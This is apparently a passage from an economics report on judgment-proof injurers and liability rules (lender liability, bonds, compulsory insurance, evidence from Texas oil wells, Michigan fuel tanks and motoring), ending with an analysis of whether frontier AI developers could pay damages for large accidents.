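These results assume that the lender can't see care either. If it can see both care and profits, Boyer and Laffont find that full lender liability leads to the best care and the right amount of lending. If it can see care but not profits, full liability leads to too little lending, and partial liability does better. Pitchford (2001), in a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, agreed that lender liability is less likely to increase accidents when lenders are wealthy and have bargaining power.

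American law on contaminated land has sometimes given lenders a reason not to monitor their borrowers. In *US v. Mirabile*, the court held Mellon Bank responsible for clean-up costs because it had been more involved in supervising the polluter than two other lenders, which were not held liable. In the later *Fleet Factors* case, the judge expected liability to encourage monitoring. Boyer and Laffont point out that a bank that monitors regularly may make itself liable by doing so. Making liability depend on supervision therefore discourages the monitoring that would make lender liability useful.

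Parent companies are probably better candidates for extended liability than banks. Shavell notes that extending liability to another party puts both parties' assets at risk, and improves the injurer's care if the other party can observe it. A parent usually chooses its subsidiary's managers and can see what they do, whereas passive shareholders can't. Che and Spier (2008) argue in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* that passive outside investors would respond to liability by demanding a larger share of the company, leaving the entrepreneur who runs it with less to lose.

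### Borrowing to keep assets from victims

Lynn LoPucki's article *Death of Liability* compares the liability system to a poker game in which people can win without putting chips in the pot, and no rule requires them to put any in. In the 1990s, New York's taxi and livery accidents rose by 41%, and many victims couldn't collect what courts had awarded them. Taxi owners had often limited what they could lose by borrowing heavily against their medallions, the licences to run a cab. A medallion was worth about $275,000, but these loans left little of that for victims.

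Che and Spier use a simplified taxi business to show why. An entrepreneur has to borrow $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and the business will earn another $200. There is a 20% chance that it will cause harm of $1,000. An effort that costs the entrepreneur the equivalent of $18 would cut the chance to 10%, which is worthwhile because it prevents $100 of expected harm. Lenders can't see whether the entrepreneur makes this effort, and they charge no interest on a safe loan.

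If the loan is senior, the lender collects before accident victims do. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victims get the $200. The loan is safe, so the entrepreneur owes only $300 and has the full $200 to lose. Making the effort saves him $20 on average, so he does.

Suppose instead that the law puts victims ahead of the lender. After an accident, they would collect the whole $500 and the lender would get nothing. Even if the lender expects the entrepreneur to be careful, it has to ask for $333 to break even. He then has only $167 to lose, so effort would save him $16.70 on average, which is too little to make it worthwhile. A lender that foresees this will ask for $375, which leaves him with $125. Putting victims first therefore raises what they recover after an accident from $200 to $500 but doubles the chance of an accident, and their average uncompensated losses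 rise from $80 to $100.

For a loan of a given size, senior debt makes the borrower more careful. But he also chooses how much to borrow. He can borrow $500 against the medallion and the future earnings, spend the extra $200, and have nothing left to lose. He then takes no care, and his victims get no compensation.

The general argument is short. Let v be what the firm will have, K its senior debt, and F(v − K) the probability that the harm is small enough for the firm to pay in full. An extra dollar of senior debt gives the owner a dollar now. He gives up a dollar for it later only if the firm turns out to be solvent, because otherwise the dollar comes from the victims. His expected gain is therefore

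1 − F(v − K)

which is the probability of insolvency. This is never negative, so he keeps borrowing until K equals v. Even a firm that could have paid for the worst possible accident will make itself judgment-proof in this way.

Making the lender pay whatever the victims can't collect from the firm also stops the excessive borrowing, but it raises the price of the loan further. The lender would ask for at least $389, leaving the entrepreneur with at most $111 at stake and too little reason to make the effort. Che and Spier find that full lender liability does worse than paying victims first if the harm can exceed what the firm will have, though both do better than no rule. Pitchford's partial liability avoided this problem because his lender could collect more after an accident than if none had happened. Che and Spier assume ordinary loans and shares, under which causing more harm never increases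 what the firm owes its investors.

Che and Spier propose a limited seniority rule, which lets debt rank ahead of victims only up to the amount the business needs, $300 in the example. Any further loan ranks behind the victims, so its lender has to charge for the risk of an accident, and the entrepreneur can no longer borrow at the victims' expense. He borrows $300 without interest and makes the effort. They prove that no other combination of loan size, ordinary financing and lender liability would produce more care in their model.

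The limit also doesn't have to be exact. A limit that is too low but above zero still does better than paying victims first, and one that is too high but below v still does better than no limit.

All this assumes that the owner can put the borrowed cash out of victims' reach. Steven Schwarcz objected to LoPucki that selling or pledging an asset only exchanges it for money, which victims can collect if it stays in the firm. In an earlier draft, Che and Spier (2005) list ways of removing it, including paying dividends, buying back shares, raising salaries and buying a house that the law protects from creditors. Large firms may find this harder because their banks and trading partners may insist on a reserve of unpledged assets, from which victims can also collect.

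### Dividends and the size of firms

A firm can also pay out its profits as it earns them. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, a Berkeley working paper (Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997), shows that a firm that an accident could bankrupt does best to pay out its profits immediately. Retained profit adds to what its shareholders would lose in an accident and brings them nothing in return. Earning profits therefore won't reliably make a firm more careful.

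This also weakens Beard's finding that judgment-proof firms may take too much care because victims in effect bear part of the cost of that care. If the firm would otherwise have paid the money to its shareholders, each dollar spent on care costs them a full dollar. Van ’t Veld and colleagues conclude that judgment-proof firms then always take too little care, at least if they have no debt.

Even when a firm pays dividends immediately, its shareholders still stand to lose the firm and its future profits. A monopolist is worth more than a competitive firm, so it takes more care. But the paper proves that a monopolist valuable enough to take the best care must be charging too much.

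Liability can change the size of firms too. Van ’t Veld and colleagues find that if large firms have no advantage in production or safety, only the smallest firms survive, because they leave more of the harm unpaid. They report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, the year after the Oil Pollution Act effectively removed dollar limits on liability for spills. The figures don't show how much of the rise came after the Act. Che and Spier cite a study by Ringleb and Wiggins that attributed a 20% increase in small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large firms contracting out risky work. They also cite a study by Brooks that found that the oil industry overall became more integrated as liability increased.

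If large firms are so much better at preventing accidents that one with twice as many plants has no more accidents in total, liability instead favours large firms and is almost certain to improve welfare. If their advantage is smaller, liability may replace them with small firms that cost more to run or have more accidents, and society may be worse off.

Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that an asset requirement may not stop the drift towards small firms if firms can't bring in outside money and have to meet the requirement by being worth more. Suppose a plant earns 10 a year and has a ruinous accident every 20 years on average. A firm with one plant earns 200 on average before it fails. A firm with two plants earns 20 a year but lasts only ten years on average, so it also earns 200. (Interest, ignored here, slightly favours the larger firm.) If two plants are even a little harder to run safely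 than one, the smaller firm can meet the requirement while charging a lower price, and it drives the larger firm out of the market.

### Capital that stays where victims can reach it

To see how much it would matter if owners could evade the rules, suppose each of the four owners can withdraw whatever remains in the firm after an official has checked its assets and, where insurance is compulsory, the firm has paid its premium.

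| Regime | Assets stay in the firm | Owners take them out |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 21.3 | −260 |
| Asset floor of 250 | 22 | −130 |
| z = 1,000, insurers see care | 64 | 63.6 |
| z = 1,000, care hidden | 27.2 | 0 |

Under the minimum asset requirement, the two firms with 250 pass the check, then pay the money out and take no care. If insurers can't see how much care a firm takes, they expect none and charge a firm with 250 about 83, so no firm enters. Che and Spier reach a similar conclusion about compulsory insurance without monitoring. With partial cover, the firm borrows against the assets the policy leaves exposed, and with full cover it has none exposed, so it takes no care in either case.

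Evasion hardly weakens insurance when insurers can observe care, because the premium still falls when the firm is more careful. This comparison applies Che and Spier's reasoning to Shavell's rules and isn't a result in either paper. If it is right, evasion strengthens the case for insurance wherever insurers can monitor care, and an asset check alone is a weak substitute.

The models seem to imply, but don't prove, that the required capital has to belong to the company that will owe the damages, be free of claims that rank ahead of the victims, and stay in the company until victims have had time to sue. This means limiting dividends as well as debt. The limited seniority rule partly meets these conditions through bankruptcy law. In the taxi example, it reserves the $200 of earnings for victims, but it wouldn't stop an owner from paying out earnings before anyone sued.

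A parent company's wealth doesn't help victims if the dangerous work takes place in a subsidiary that rents everything it uses. Che and Spier note that the senior debt in their model can represent this arrangement, with the parent as the lender. They also mention a 1966 case in which a cab company put each cab into its own corporation, and the court held that having too little capital was not enough reason to disregard the corporations' separate legal status. A requirement proportional to a company's size would encourage such splitting, but one based on the harm each company could cause would not, because every new company would have to meet it in full.

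A firm can also comply on paper by buying its policy from a captive, an insurer that the firm itself owns. If the owner of a firm with 250 moves 100 into a captive, and the captive issues a policy for the rest of the required 1,000, victims can still collect only 250. The premium stays within the group, and the firm takes the same care as it would with no rule. A captive with enough money of its own to pay the claim would change this, but the rule would then work as a capital requirement. If the captive reinsures with an outside company, that company has the usual reason to check how much care the firm takes. Officials would therefore need to examine the captive's assets and reinsurance as well as the policy, unless they ban captives altogether, as one proposal for AI developers would.

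Unlike an insurer, a surety can recover from the firm what it pays to victims. Suppose every firm needs cover of 1,000, whatever it owns, and nobody can see how careful it is. With an ordinary policy, a firm has nothing to lose, and the four firms contribute nothing to the total. With a bond, the surety pays the victims and then takes everything the firm has left, so the firm still has a reason to be careful. If the firms' assets stay in place, the total is 27.2, the same as when insurance had to cover only the gap.

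The surety also has a reason to keep the assets in place, since it can't recover money the owner has removed. It is in much the same position as Pitchford's lender. If the bond is for 250 and the owner has 90 in the firm and 160 elsewhere, the surety can refuse to issue the bond until she pledges all 250. The surety then expects to lose nothing and can charge almost nothing, and the owner has as much reason to take care as her wealth allows. For any larger bond, the surety has to charge for the part it could never recover, and that charge leaves her with less to lose.

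## Evidence from oil wells, fuel tanks, motoring and the laboratory

In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond or arrange similar cover for environmental damage. Operators must plug wells that stop producing, because brine, oil and gas can otherwise escape into groundwater or the air. An operator that goes bankrupt before plugging a well leaves an "orphan" well, and the state may have to pay to plug it.

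Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of this law. Many of the producers were judgment-proof. Those in the smallest fifth had annual revenue of less than about $27,000, and four-fifths of all producers had less than about $1.05 million. The paper's online appendix puts the damage from contaminating a single water source at about $4.3 million.

### Who left the Texas oil industry

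Texas producers must renew their licences every year, in a month assigned by the regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas. The bond requirement took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only from its next renewal, so the last firms came under it in February 2003. Firms with different renewal months were similar in size. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already needed a bond with that of firms that didn't yet, in the same month and at the same oil price. To measure how many firms the rule drove out, he compared exit rates just before and just after March 2002.

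The table gives the percentage of firms already producing before 1997 that left in each year. Years run from March to February, so the requirement took effect during the year labelled 2002.

| Size of firm | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 8.4 | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
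| Largest fifth | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| All firms | 6.7 | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

After allowing for oil prices and the time of year, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. When he uses Louisiana producers as a comparison group, the estimate is 7.5 points, so a national shock to the industry can't explain the rise. The effect is large for the smallest firms and close to zero for the largest. Exits among the smallest fifth of firms had already risen in 2001, perhaps because some owners gave up as soon as the law passed.

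Shavell's model predicts this exclusion, but the excluded firms' oil mostly stayed in production. In the year of the change, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms passed to an unrelated operator, compared with 9.0% in the years on either side. For their better leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Leases held by the largest fifth changed hands no more often than usual. Output fell by about 5% at the smallest four-fifths of firms once they needed a bond, and most of that production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

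Excluding a firm does less social harm than in Shavell's model if a safer firm can take over the site. In Boomhower's model, a small producer that expects bankruptcy to spare it from paying for part of the damage it causes has lower costs, so it can offer the landowner more and outbid a safer rival. Removing that advantage shifts some sites to safer firms.

### Cleaner wells, and the reasons for them

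The environmental record improved sharply. The table shows Boomhower's estimates of the changes, with each firm weighted by the number of leases it operated. Orphan wells are those that departing firms left behind. A blowout is an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well.

| Outcome | All firms | Smallest four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | −25% | −33% |
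| Blowouts per active drilling rig | −69% | Not available |

The blowout figure deserves the least weight. Blowouts are rare, and half the records lack the number that would link a blowout to an operator, so Boomhower could study only the statewide total. Using Louisiana as a comparison group, he estimates that blowouts fell by 51%. Even that looks too large for a rule that barely affected the big producers, so some other cause probably contributed.

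The violations are more informative. Before the law, the smaller firms broke the water-protection rules about three times as often per lease as the industry as a whole. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that their rate then fell by a third, while the large drillers' record showed no meaningful change. The fall occurred within the group of small firms, so a shift of leases to large firms can't explain it. It could be explained by the departure of the small firms with the worst records, which the paper also reports.

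A rough calculation suggests that their departure doesn't explain the whole fall. Boomhower's estimates by size imply that the requirement drove out about 7% of the smallest four-fifths of firms. If those firms held an average number of leases, and the others didn't change their behaviour, the firms that left must have broken the rules about five times as often as the average small firm to produce a fall of a third. If they held fewer leases than average, which is likely, they must have broken the rules even more often for each lease they held. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some of the remaining firms also became more careful.

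Boomhower dates the fall in violations from June 2001, when the law passed, but nobody needed a bond until the following March. Premiums therefore can't have caused the initial improvement. However, insurers looked at a driller's safety record as well as its ability to pay for damage, so a firm that expected to need cover had a reason to improve its record in advance. Boomhower also checked the Railroad Commission's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 and found that most were procedural, such as electronic filing.

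The fall in orphan wells raises a different problem, because the firms that left before the requirement and those that left after it were different kinds of firm, as well as having different amounts at stake. Firms that left because they couldn't or wouldn't get a bond count as exits before the requirement, while every firm that left from March 2003 onwards had already passed an insurer's or surety's checks. The Commission's database also omits wells that the state has since plugged. Boomhower sees no reason to think that the state favoured wells from either period when choosing which to plug, though bond money might have paid for plugging some of the later ones.

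Producers in Texas can't put their assets beyond the state's reach by borrowing against them, because the state's claim on an insolvent producer for environmental costs ranks ahead of secured debt. This largely removes a complication discussed in the previous section, so cover and assets worked together more as they do in Shavell's model than they would in New York's taxi business.

### Whether the lost oil was worth its cost

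Boomhower puts the damage from an orphan well at about $119,900. Before the rule, smaller firms that left the industry abandoned about 0.09 wells per lease, or roughly $10,700 of expected damage per lease, rising to about $17,000 among the smallest fifth of firms. These are large sums for businesses with revenue of less than $27,000 a year, particularly as many of their wells can barely have covered their costs. Some of these wells probably wouldn't have been worth running if their owners had expected to pay for the damage.

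But $109,000 of the $119,900 comes from the risk to groundwater, which Boomhower calculates from surveys of what Texas households would pay to avoid contamination and from uncertain estimates of how often orphan wells cause it. The rest, methane and the cost of plugging, totals $10,900. If those were the only damage, the expected cost per lease would be less than $1,000, and the case against the small producers would be much weaker. Boomhower urges caution with these numbers. They also leave out explosions and some other harms that are hard to value, so the true figure could be higher.

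In total, orphan wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. At $119,900 each, that is a gain of nearly $19 million a year, before counting violations and blowouts. The offsetting loss is the value of the lost production minus the cost of producing it. Boomhower concludes only that the social cost of this high-cost production may have exceeded its benefit, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

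Some of the firms that left may have been worth keeping, since underwriting costs raise the price of a bond above the losses it will cover. An operator that can't find a surety has to post the full amount in cash, and its cost of capital on that deposit can be 10% a year or more. For that operator, a bond requirement is a minimum asset requirement with the money locked up, which Easterbrook and Fischel thought was necessary for such a requirement to be effective.

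The rule also didn't end the problem. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), nearly 8,900 Texas wells had no established owner in May 2025, because the companies responsible for them were bankrupt or no longer existed. Oil & Gas Watch reported in *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) that there were more than 12,000 by April 2026, an increase of 37% in a year. One likely reason is that bonds are too small. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 states it examined, the required bonds didn't cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

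Owners can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, traced hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas, California, Colorado and Pennsylvania from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely than others to have been plugged five years later. The gap was largest, at about 13 points, between wells that one small firm sold to another and wells that stayed with a large firm.

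A sale to a small operator can be efficient, since a firm with lower running costs may keep an old well profitable for longer. It can also let a solvent company shed its liability. Transferred wells produced about as much as others afterwards but were less likely to be plugged, which looks more like shedding liability, though both motives can operate together. In 2002 the bond requirement moved leases from small firms towards large ones. But if bonds cost much less than plugging, solvent owners still gain from transferring their oldest wells to small firms.

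### Underground fuel tanks

The Texas rule simultaneously changed the terms of cover, the set of firms and the amount each firm had at stake. We can learn more about pricing from a change in Michigan in the mid-1990s, because owners of underground fuel tanks there had to have cover both before and after it.

Federal rules from 1988 require owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to hold at least $1 million of cover per leak from a private insurer or to join a state fund with comparable cover. Large fuel companies can insure themselves if they pass a strict financial test, so the rules accept assets in place of a policy, as Shavell's rules do. Many stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a serious leak can easily cost more than all the station's future profits are worth.

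Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged a station the same whether its tanks were safe or about to leak. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, and station owners had to buy private policies whose premiums depended on the risk.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared Michigan with surrounding states that kept their funds, using 14 years of records on individual stations. After the switch, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to those states. They calculate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million, at an average clean-up cost of $125,000 per leak.

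Corrosion causes most serious leaks, and much of the best protection against it is equipment that an insurer can check. Unlike bare steel tanks, fibreglass tanks don't corrode, and a double wall reduces the risk to almost nothing. Yin and colleagues conclude that private insurers gave owners a financial reason to replace or close leak-prone tanks before an accident. Other precautions, such as regular pressure tests and careful checks of fuel stocks after each delivery, are harder for an insurer to check.

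Several other explanations fit the facts less well. Federal technical standards for tanks grew stricter until December 1998, which should have reduced leaks everywhere, but the comparison with neighbouring states accounts for that. Safer owners didn't sort themselves into private insurance, because wherever a subsidised fund existed, it was the better deal for everyone. An expectation of fewer leaks didn't lead Michigan to close its fund, since the evidence at the time suggested that it faced a larger clean-up problem than other states. Owners with private policies might have wanted to hide leaks to keep their premiums down, but the federal penalty for failing to report one was $11,000 a day.

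The comparison is close to the one in Shavell's model between hidden and observable care. A flat charge gives the owner the same incentives as a premium from an insurer that can't see care, since a safer tank doesn't lower the bill. Switching to risk-based premiums should therefore raise care, and it did. But the switch probably also made old tanks more expensive to run, because the state funds had shifted part of the cost to taxpayers. Some owners closed tanks instead of replacing them, so part of the fall in leaks may come from the exclusion of tanks rather than from greater care. And because everyone had cover throughout, we can't tell from the study whether compulsory insurance does better than no insurance.

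### Compulsory motor insurance

In motoring, by contrast, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) found that more insurance led to more deaths on the road. Their paper, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, covers the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which many states made liability insurance compulsory.

People may insure more where the roads are more dangerous, so a simple comparison of insurance and deaths couldn't have established this. Cohen and Dehejia used instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in insurance whose causes are unrelated to how dangerous the roads are. Their result depends on the assumption that those causes affect deaths only through insurance. It could be biased if, for example, a state made insurance compulsory because its roads were becoming more dangerous.

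In these years many states also adopted no-fault laws, which limit a driver's liability and have each driver's own insurer pay for injuries. The paper finds that the reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%, although NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a short account of the same research, gives about 10%. This supports a basic premise of all the models, that people who expect to pay for accidents cause fewer of them, but it isn't evidence about compulsory insurance.

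When insurers can't observe how much care injurers take, compulsory insurance can raise or lower accidents in Shavell's model, because it reduces both participation and care. If Cohen and Dehejia are right, the loss of care was the larger effect on American roads. This makes sense because many people need a car and will pay a good deal to keep driving. American laws also usually set a fixed amount of cover, whatever the driver owns. In a minor collision, that amount may pay the whole claim and leave even a driver with savings nothing to lose. In the model, injurers take the least care when they have nothing to lose.

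NBER's account lists ways drivers might respond, such as speeding, drinking, neglecting seat belts, and driving more often and further. An annual premium doesn't rise with each trip, so a driver who has paid it has less reason to stay at home than if he bore the risk himself. These extra trips are a different problem from carelessness. The death figures also include drivers killed by their own carelessness, whereas the models are about harm to strangers.

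*On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, finds that higher compulsory minimums for insurance cover are associated with higher death rates, other things being equal. That agrees with the model's result that extra cover can reduce care when insurers can't observe it. But this is only an association, and legislators might raise the minimum in response to an increase in serious accidents.

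Neither motoring study was designed to value the compensation that victims receive, and Cohen and Dehejia leave open what other benefits insurance might have. This evidence therefore does not show that compulsory motor insurance does more harm than good.

### Whether the results depend on what insurers can see

Accidents fell after insurers began to price risk in oil production and fuel storage, but rose with insurance coverage in motoring. This pattern fits the theory, since an insurer can check a tank and look up an oil producer's violations but can't watch a driver on the road.

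Only the fuel-tank study tests the explanation directly, though, because tank owners had to have cover throughout and the main change was whether its price depended on risk. Other differences between the industries could produce the same pattern. Oil producers and petrol stations can close, while most drivers keep driving. The studies' comparisons also differ, as the Texas study compares compulsory cover with much weaker requirements and the Michigan study compares two kinds of cover.

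Texas is also not a pure case of observable care, because many producers could meet the requirement with a surety bond, which leaves a firm with a reason to be careful even if nobody is watching. Better care in Texas might have come from the insurers' checks or from the incentive that bonds leave in place, and the results so far don't separate the two.

Motor insurers know about past claims, just as Texas insurers knew about past violations, but a record of violations may reveal more. The Railroad Commission recorded more than 11,000 violations of its water and plugging rules between 1993 and 2012, so an insurer could learn about a firm's habits long before it caused a disaster. Public inspectors had already done part of the insurer's monitoring. In an industry without such records, insurers would have to rely on equipment they can inspect, or on accidents, which may come too late.

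### Liability and insolvency in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher can assign the rules at random and see exactly how much care each person takes. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) had participants play firms that could pay for safety to lower the chance of an accident. If an accident happened, another participant in the same laboratory lost money. Everyone first earned their money by doing a task, so that they would think of it as their own.

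The experiment had six versions. Injurers faced no liability, strict liability or negligence, and the possible harm was either small enough that they could always pay for it or so large that they never could. Each injurer faced the same decision in ten rounds, and the researchers paid for one randomly chosen half of the session.

Care was all or nothing. Suppose it costs c and lowers the probability of harm from p₀ to p₁. An injurer with assets w who cares only about money pays for it under strict liability if

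c ≤ (p₀ − p₁)min(h, w)

and under negligence, where a careful injurer owes nothing, if

c ≤ p₀min(h, w)

With no liability, he never pays for it.

Participants took more care under either liability rule than under none, and the two rules worked equally well. Injurers who couldn't pay for the harm were as careful as those who could. The theory of judgment-proof injurers predicts this result here because care was a yes-or-no choice. If care costs 10 and lowers the probability of harm by 4 percentage points, anyone who stands to lose at least 250 will take it. An injurer with 400 will therefore take care whether the harm is 300 or 1,000. The theory predicts too little care only when injurers have less than 250 or can choose a little more or a little less care. So the experiment confirms that a moderate shortfall in assets can be harmless when care is a yes-or-no choice, but it leaves those more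 worrying cases open.

Its surprising result concerns people who had nothing to lose. Participants who faced no liability took far more care than the theory's prediction of none, and liability added much less than predicted. They may have been thinking of the person who would lose money. (An earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter had no real victim, and Angelova and colleagues list this among the differences that could explain why it found that strict liability and negligence were not equivalent.)

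If people behave like this outside the laboratory, the case for excluding those with few assets is weaker than the model implies, because even the poorest injurers would take some care. Shavell's condition for a minimum asset requirement assumes that they take none. It is unclear how far this applies to companies. A manager who answers to shareholders and will never meet the victims may act more like the injurer in the model.

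Pannequin and Ropaul, in *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, tested how people respond to insurance itself. Participants could spend money to make an accident less harmful, and in some rounds they could also buy liability cover at a fair price. The cover could not exceed the damages, so a person who limited the harm needed less cover and paid a lower premium. Because of this saving, the option to insure should, in theory, have made no difference to how careful people were.

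Being able to insure made a large difference under strict liability. When participants knew the probability of an accident and couldn't insure, most spent more than the best amount on care. When they could insure, most spent too little. Under negligence, most chose the best amount whether or not they could insure, which fits the theoretical advantage of negligence described earlier.

The result under strict liability gives reason for caution about relying on premiums that track care. These participants could have lowered their total cost by being more careful, but many treated insurance as a substitute for care. Michigan's station owners responded to risk-based prices as the theory predicts, perhaps because an insurer's quotation makes the saving from a new tank obvious, whereas participants in the experiment had to work out the saving themselves.

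Pannequin and Ropaul also ran versions in which participants knew the probability only roughly, as they often would with an unfamiliar technology. Behaviour under strict liability became more erratic and depended on how people felt about the uncertainty, while most people under negligence still took the best level of care. Insurance was voluntary in this experiment, and all the injurers could pay for the worst possible harm because Pannequin and Ropaul deliberately left insolvency for later research.

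Neither experiment compares a minimum asset requirement with compulsory insurance, and in both, every injurer was already in the business. A direct comparison would have to let participants decide whether to take part in the activity, because an asset requirement works mainly by keeping people out. In related experiments, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2017) varied injurers' solvency to compare rules for sharing liability, and Ancev and Merrett (2018) studied security bonds in gas development.

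## How much frontier AI developers could pay, and whom a capital requirement would exclude

The oil producers that left Texas when it began to require bonds were mostly tiny businesses. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include some of the richest firms in the world. Even the richest can be judgment-proof, because some of the harms people fear from advanced AI would cost more than any firm could pay.

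### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether these developers could pay damages of about $20 billion. He chose that figure because he thought commercial insurers couldn't cover more than that for any one company. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which didn't fund the paper.)

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral, Cohere and Anthropic looked likely to fail, because their main assets were know-how and staff, which victims can't sell. OpenAI probably didn't have the cash but might have been able to raise it. Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness isn't the industry's main problem, since he had earlier argued that it was. He now gives more weight to the race for market share, the fact that safety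 research benefits rivals as much as the firm that pays for it, and founders' overconfidence.

Some of his figures are already badly out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and a market value of around $2 trillion after the first day's trading. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. It then sold new shares at $83 each, about 956 million of them according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, which raised about $79 billion before fees. Damages of $20 billion would take roughly a tenth of the cash, short-term investments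 and share proceeds combined.

OpenAI is harder to judge because its shares aren't publicly traded and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from press reports. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an operating loss of $10.9 billion and a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It may well hold $20 billion, but it needs a large reserve to keep operating, and if it paid that sum to victims it would have to find new investors within months.

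Most of the leading developers therefore seem to pass the $20 billion test now. The test is limited to harm that insurers could cover, which makes sense because Trout's subject is insurance, but it doesn't show whether developers could pay for the worst accidents.

Trout also thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. In Shavell's model, too, an asset requirement doesn't change how much care a firm takes if it already has the money. Trout's thought experiment is therefore a better argument against capital requirements than against the importance of the judgment-proof problem.

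### Why a valuation is not a fund for victims

Victims couldn't collect Anthropic's $2 trillion. The shares belong to shareholders, who don't have to pay the company's debts. The company can turn its value into money for victims only by selling new shares, borrowing or selling the business, and after a disaster it would have to do so at whatever price investors would then pay. If A is the cash and other assets it can sell, and V is the value of the business after the accident, the most it can pay is

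A + V

because new investors won't put in more than they expect to get back.

Suppose a developer has a market value of $1.5 trillion, with $200 billion in cash and a business worth $1.3 trillion. Its model causes $300 billion of harm. If the accident doesn't affect the business, the company can sell shares to raise the missing $100 billion and pay everyone. But if customers leave and a government orders it to withdraw the model, the business might be worth only $50 billion. The company can then pay at most $250 billion, so it is judgment-proof for harm equal to a fifth of its former value. Valuations can also fall quickly without an accident. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026, after it disclosed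 some financial details.

Cash is a better guide to what victims could collect, but other creditors also have claims on it. Anthropic's prospectus includes $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash, because its revenue varies with use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. An accident that drove customers away could also leave it short of cash.

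In bankruptcy, unsecured creditors generally share what is left in proportion to what they are owed. If a developer had cash of 200, owed suppliers 441, and caused harm of 100, its victims would get only 37, even though it had twice the cash needed to pay them in full. Suppliers would claim less if they could rent the capacity to someone else, but that might be difficult after an AI disaster. Net assets, which Trout used to judge the large firms, usually leave out commitments to future purchases.

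The valuation does matter for deterrence. In the example where the business falls to 50, the shareholders lose all 1,500 because of an accident that caused 300 of harm. That gives them more than enough reason to avoid it, provided that managers act in their interest and the accident would be traced to the company. Van ’t Veld and colleagues made a similar point about firms that pay out their profits, and Trout criticises the basic model for ignoring future profits. But if the harm were 16,000, the same shareholders would stop spending on care when another dollar would still prevent almost $11 of expected harm.

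### From millions to trillions

The leading developers aren't, in practice, judgment-proof for harms of millions of dollars. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, such as losses from chatbots that make things up, although insurers are adding more exclusions.

The large technology companies and Anthropic could pay damages of several billion dollars, but damages that large would very likely ruin Imbue, Mistral and Cohere. In mid-2025, by Trout's figures, Imbue had annualised revenue of less than $10 million, Mistral about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million, though all three have probably grown since. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a figure of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina. An accident that size is probably near the limit of what the richest developers could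 pay if their businesses survived it.

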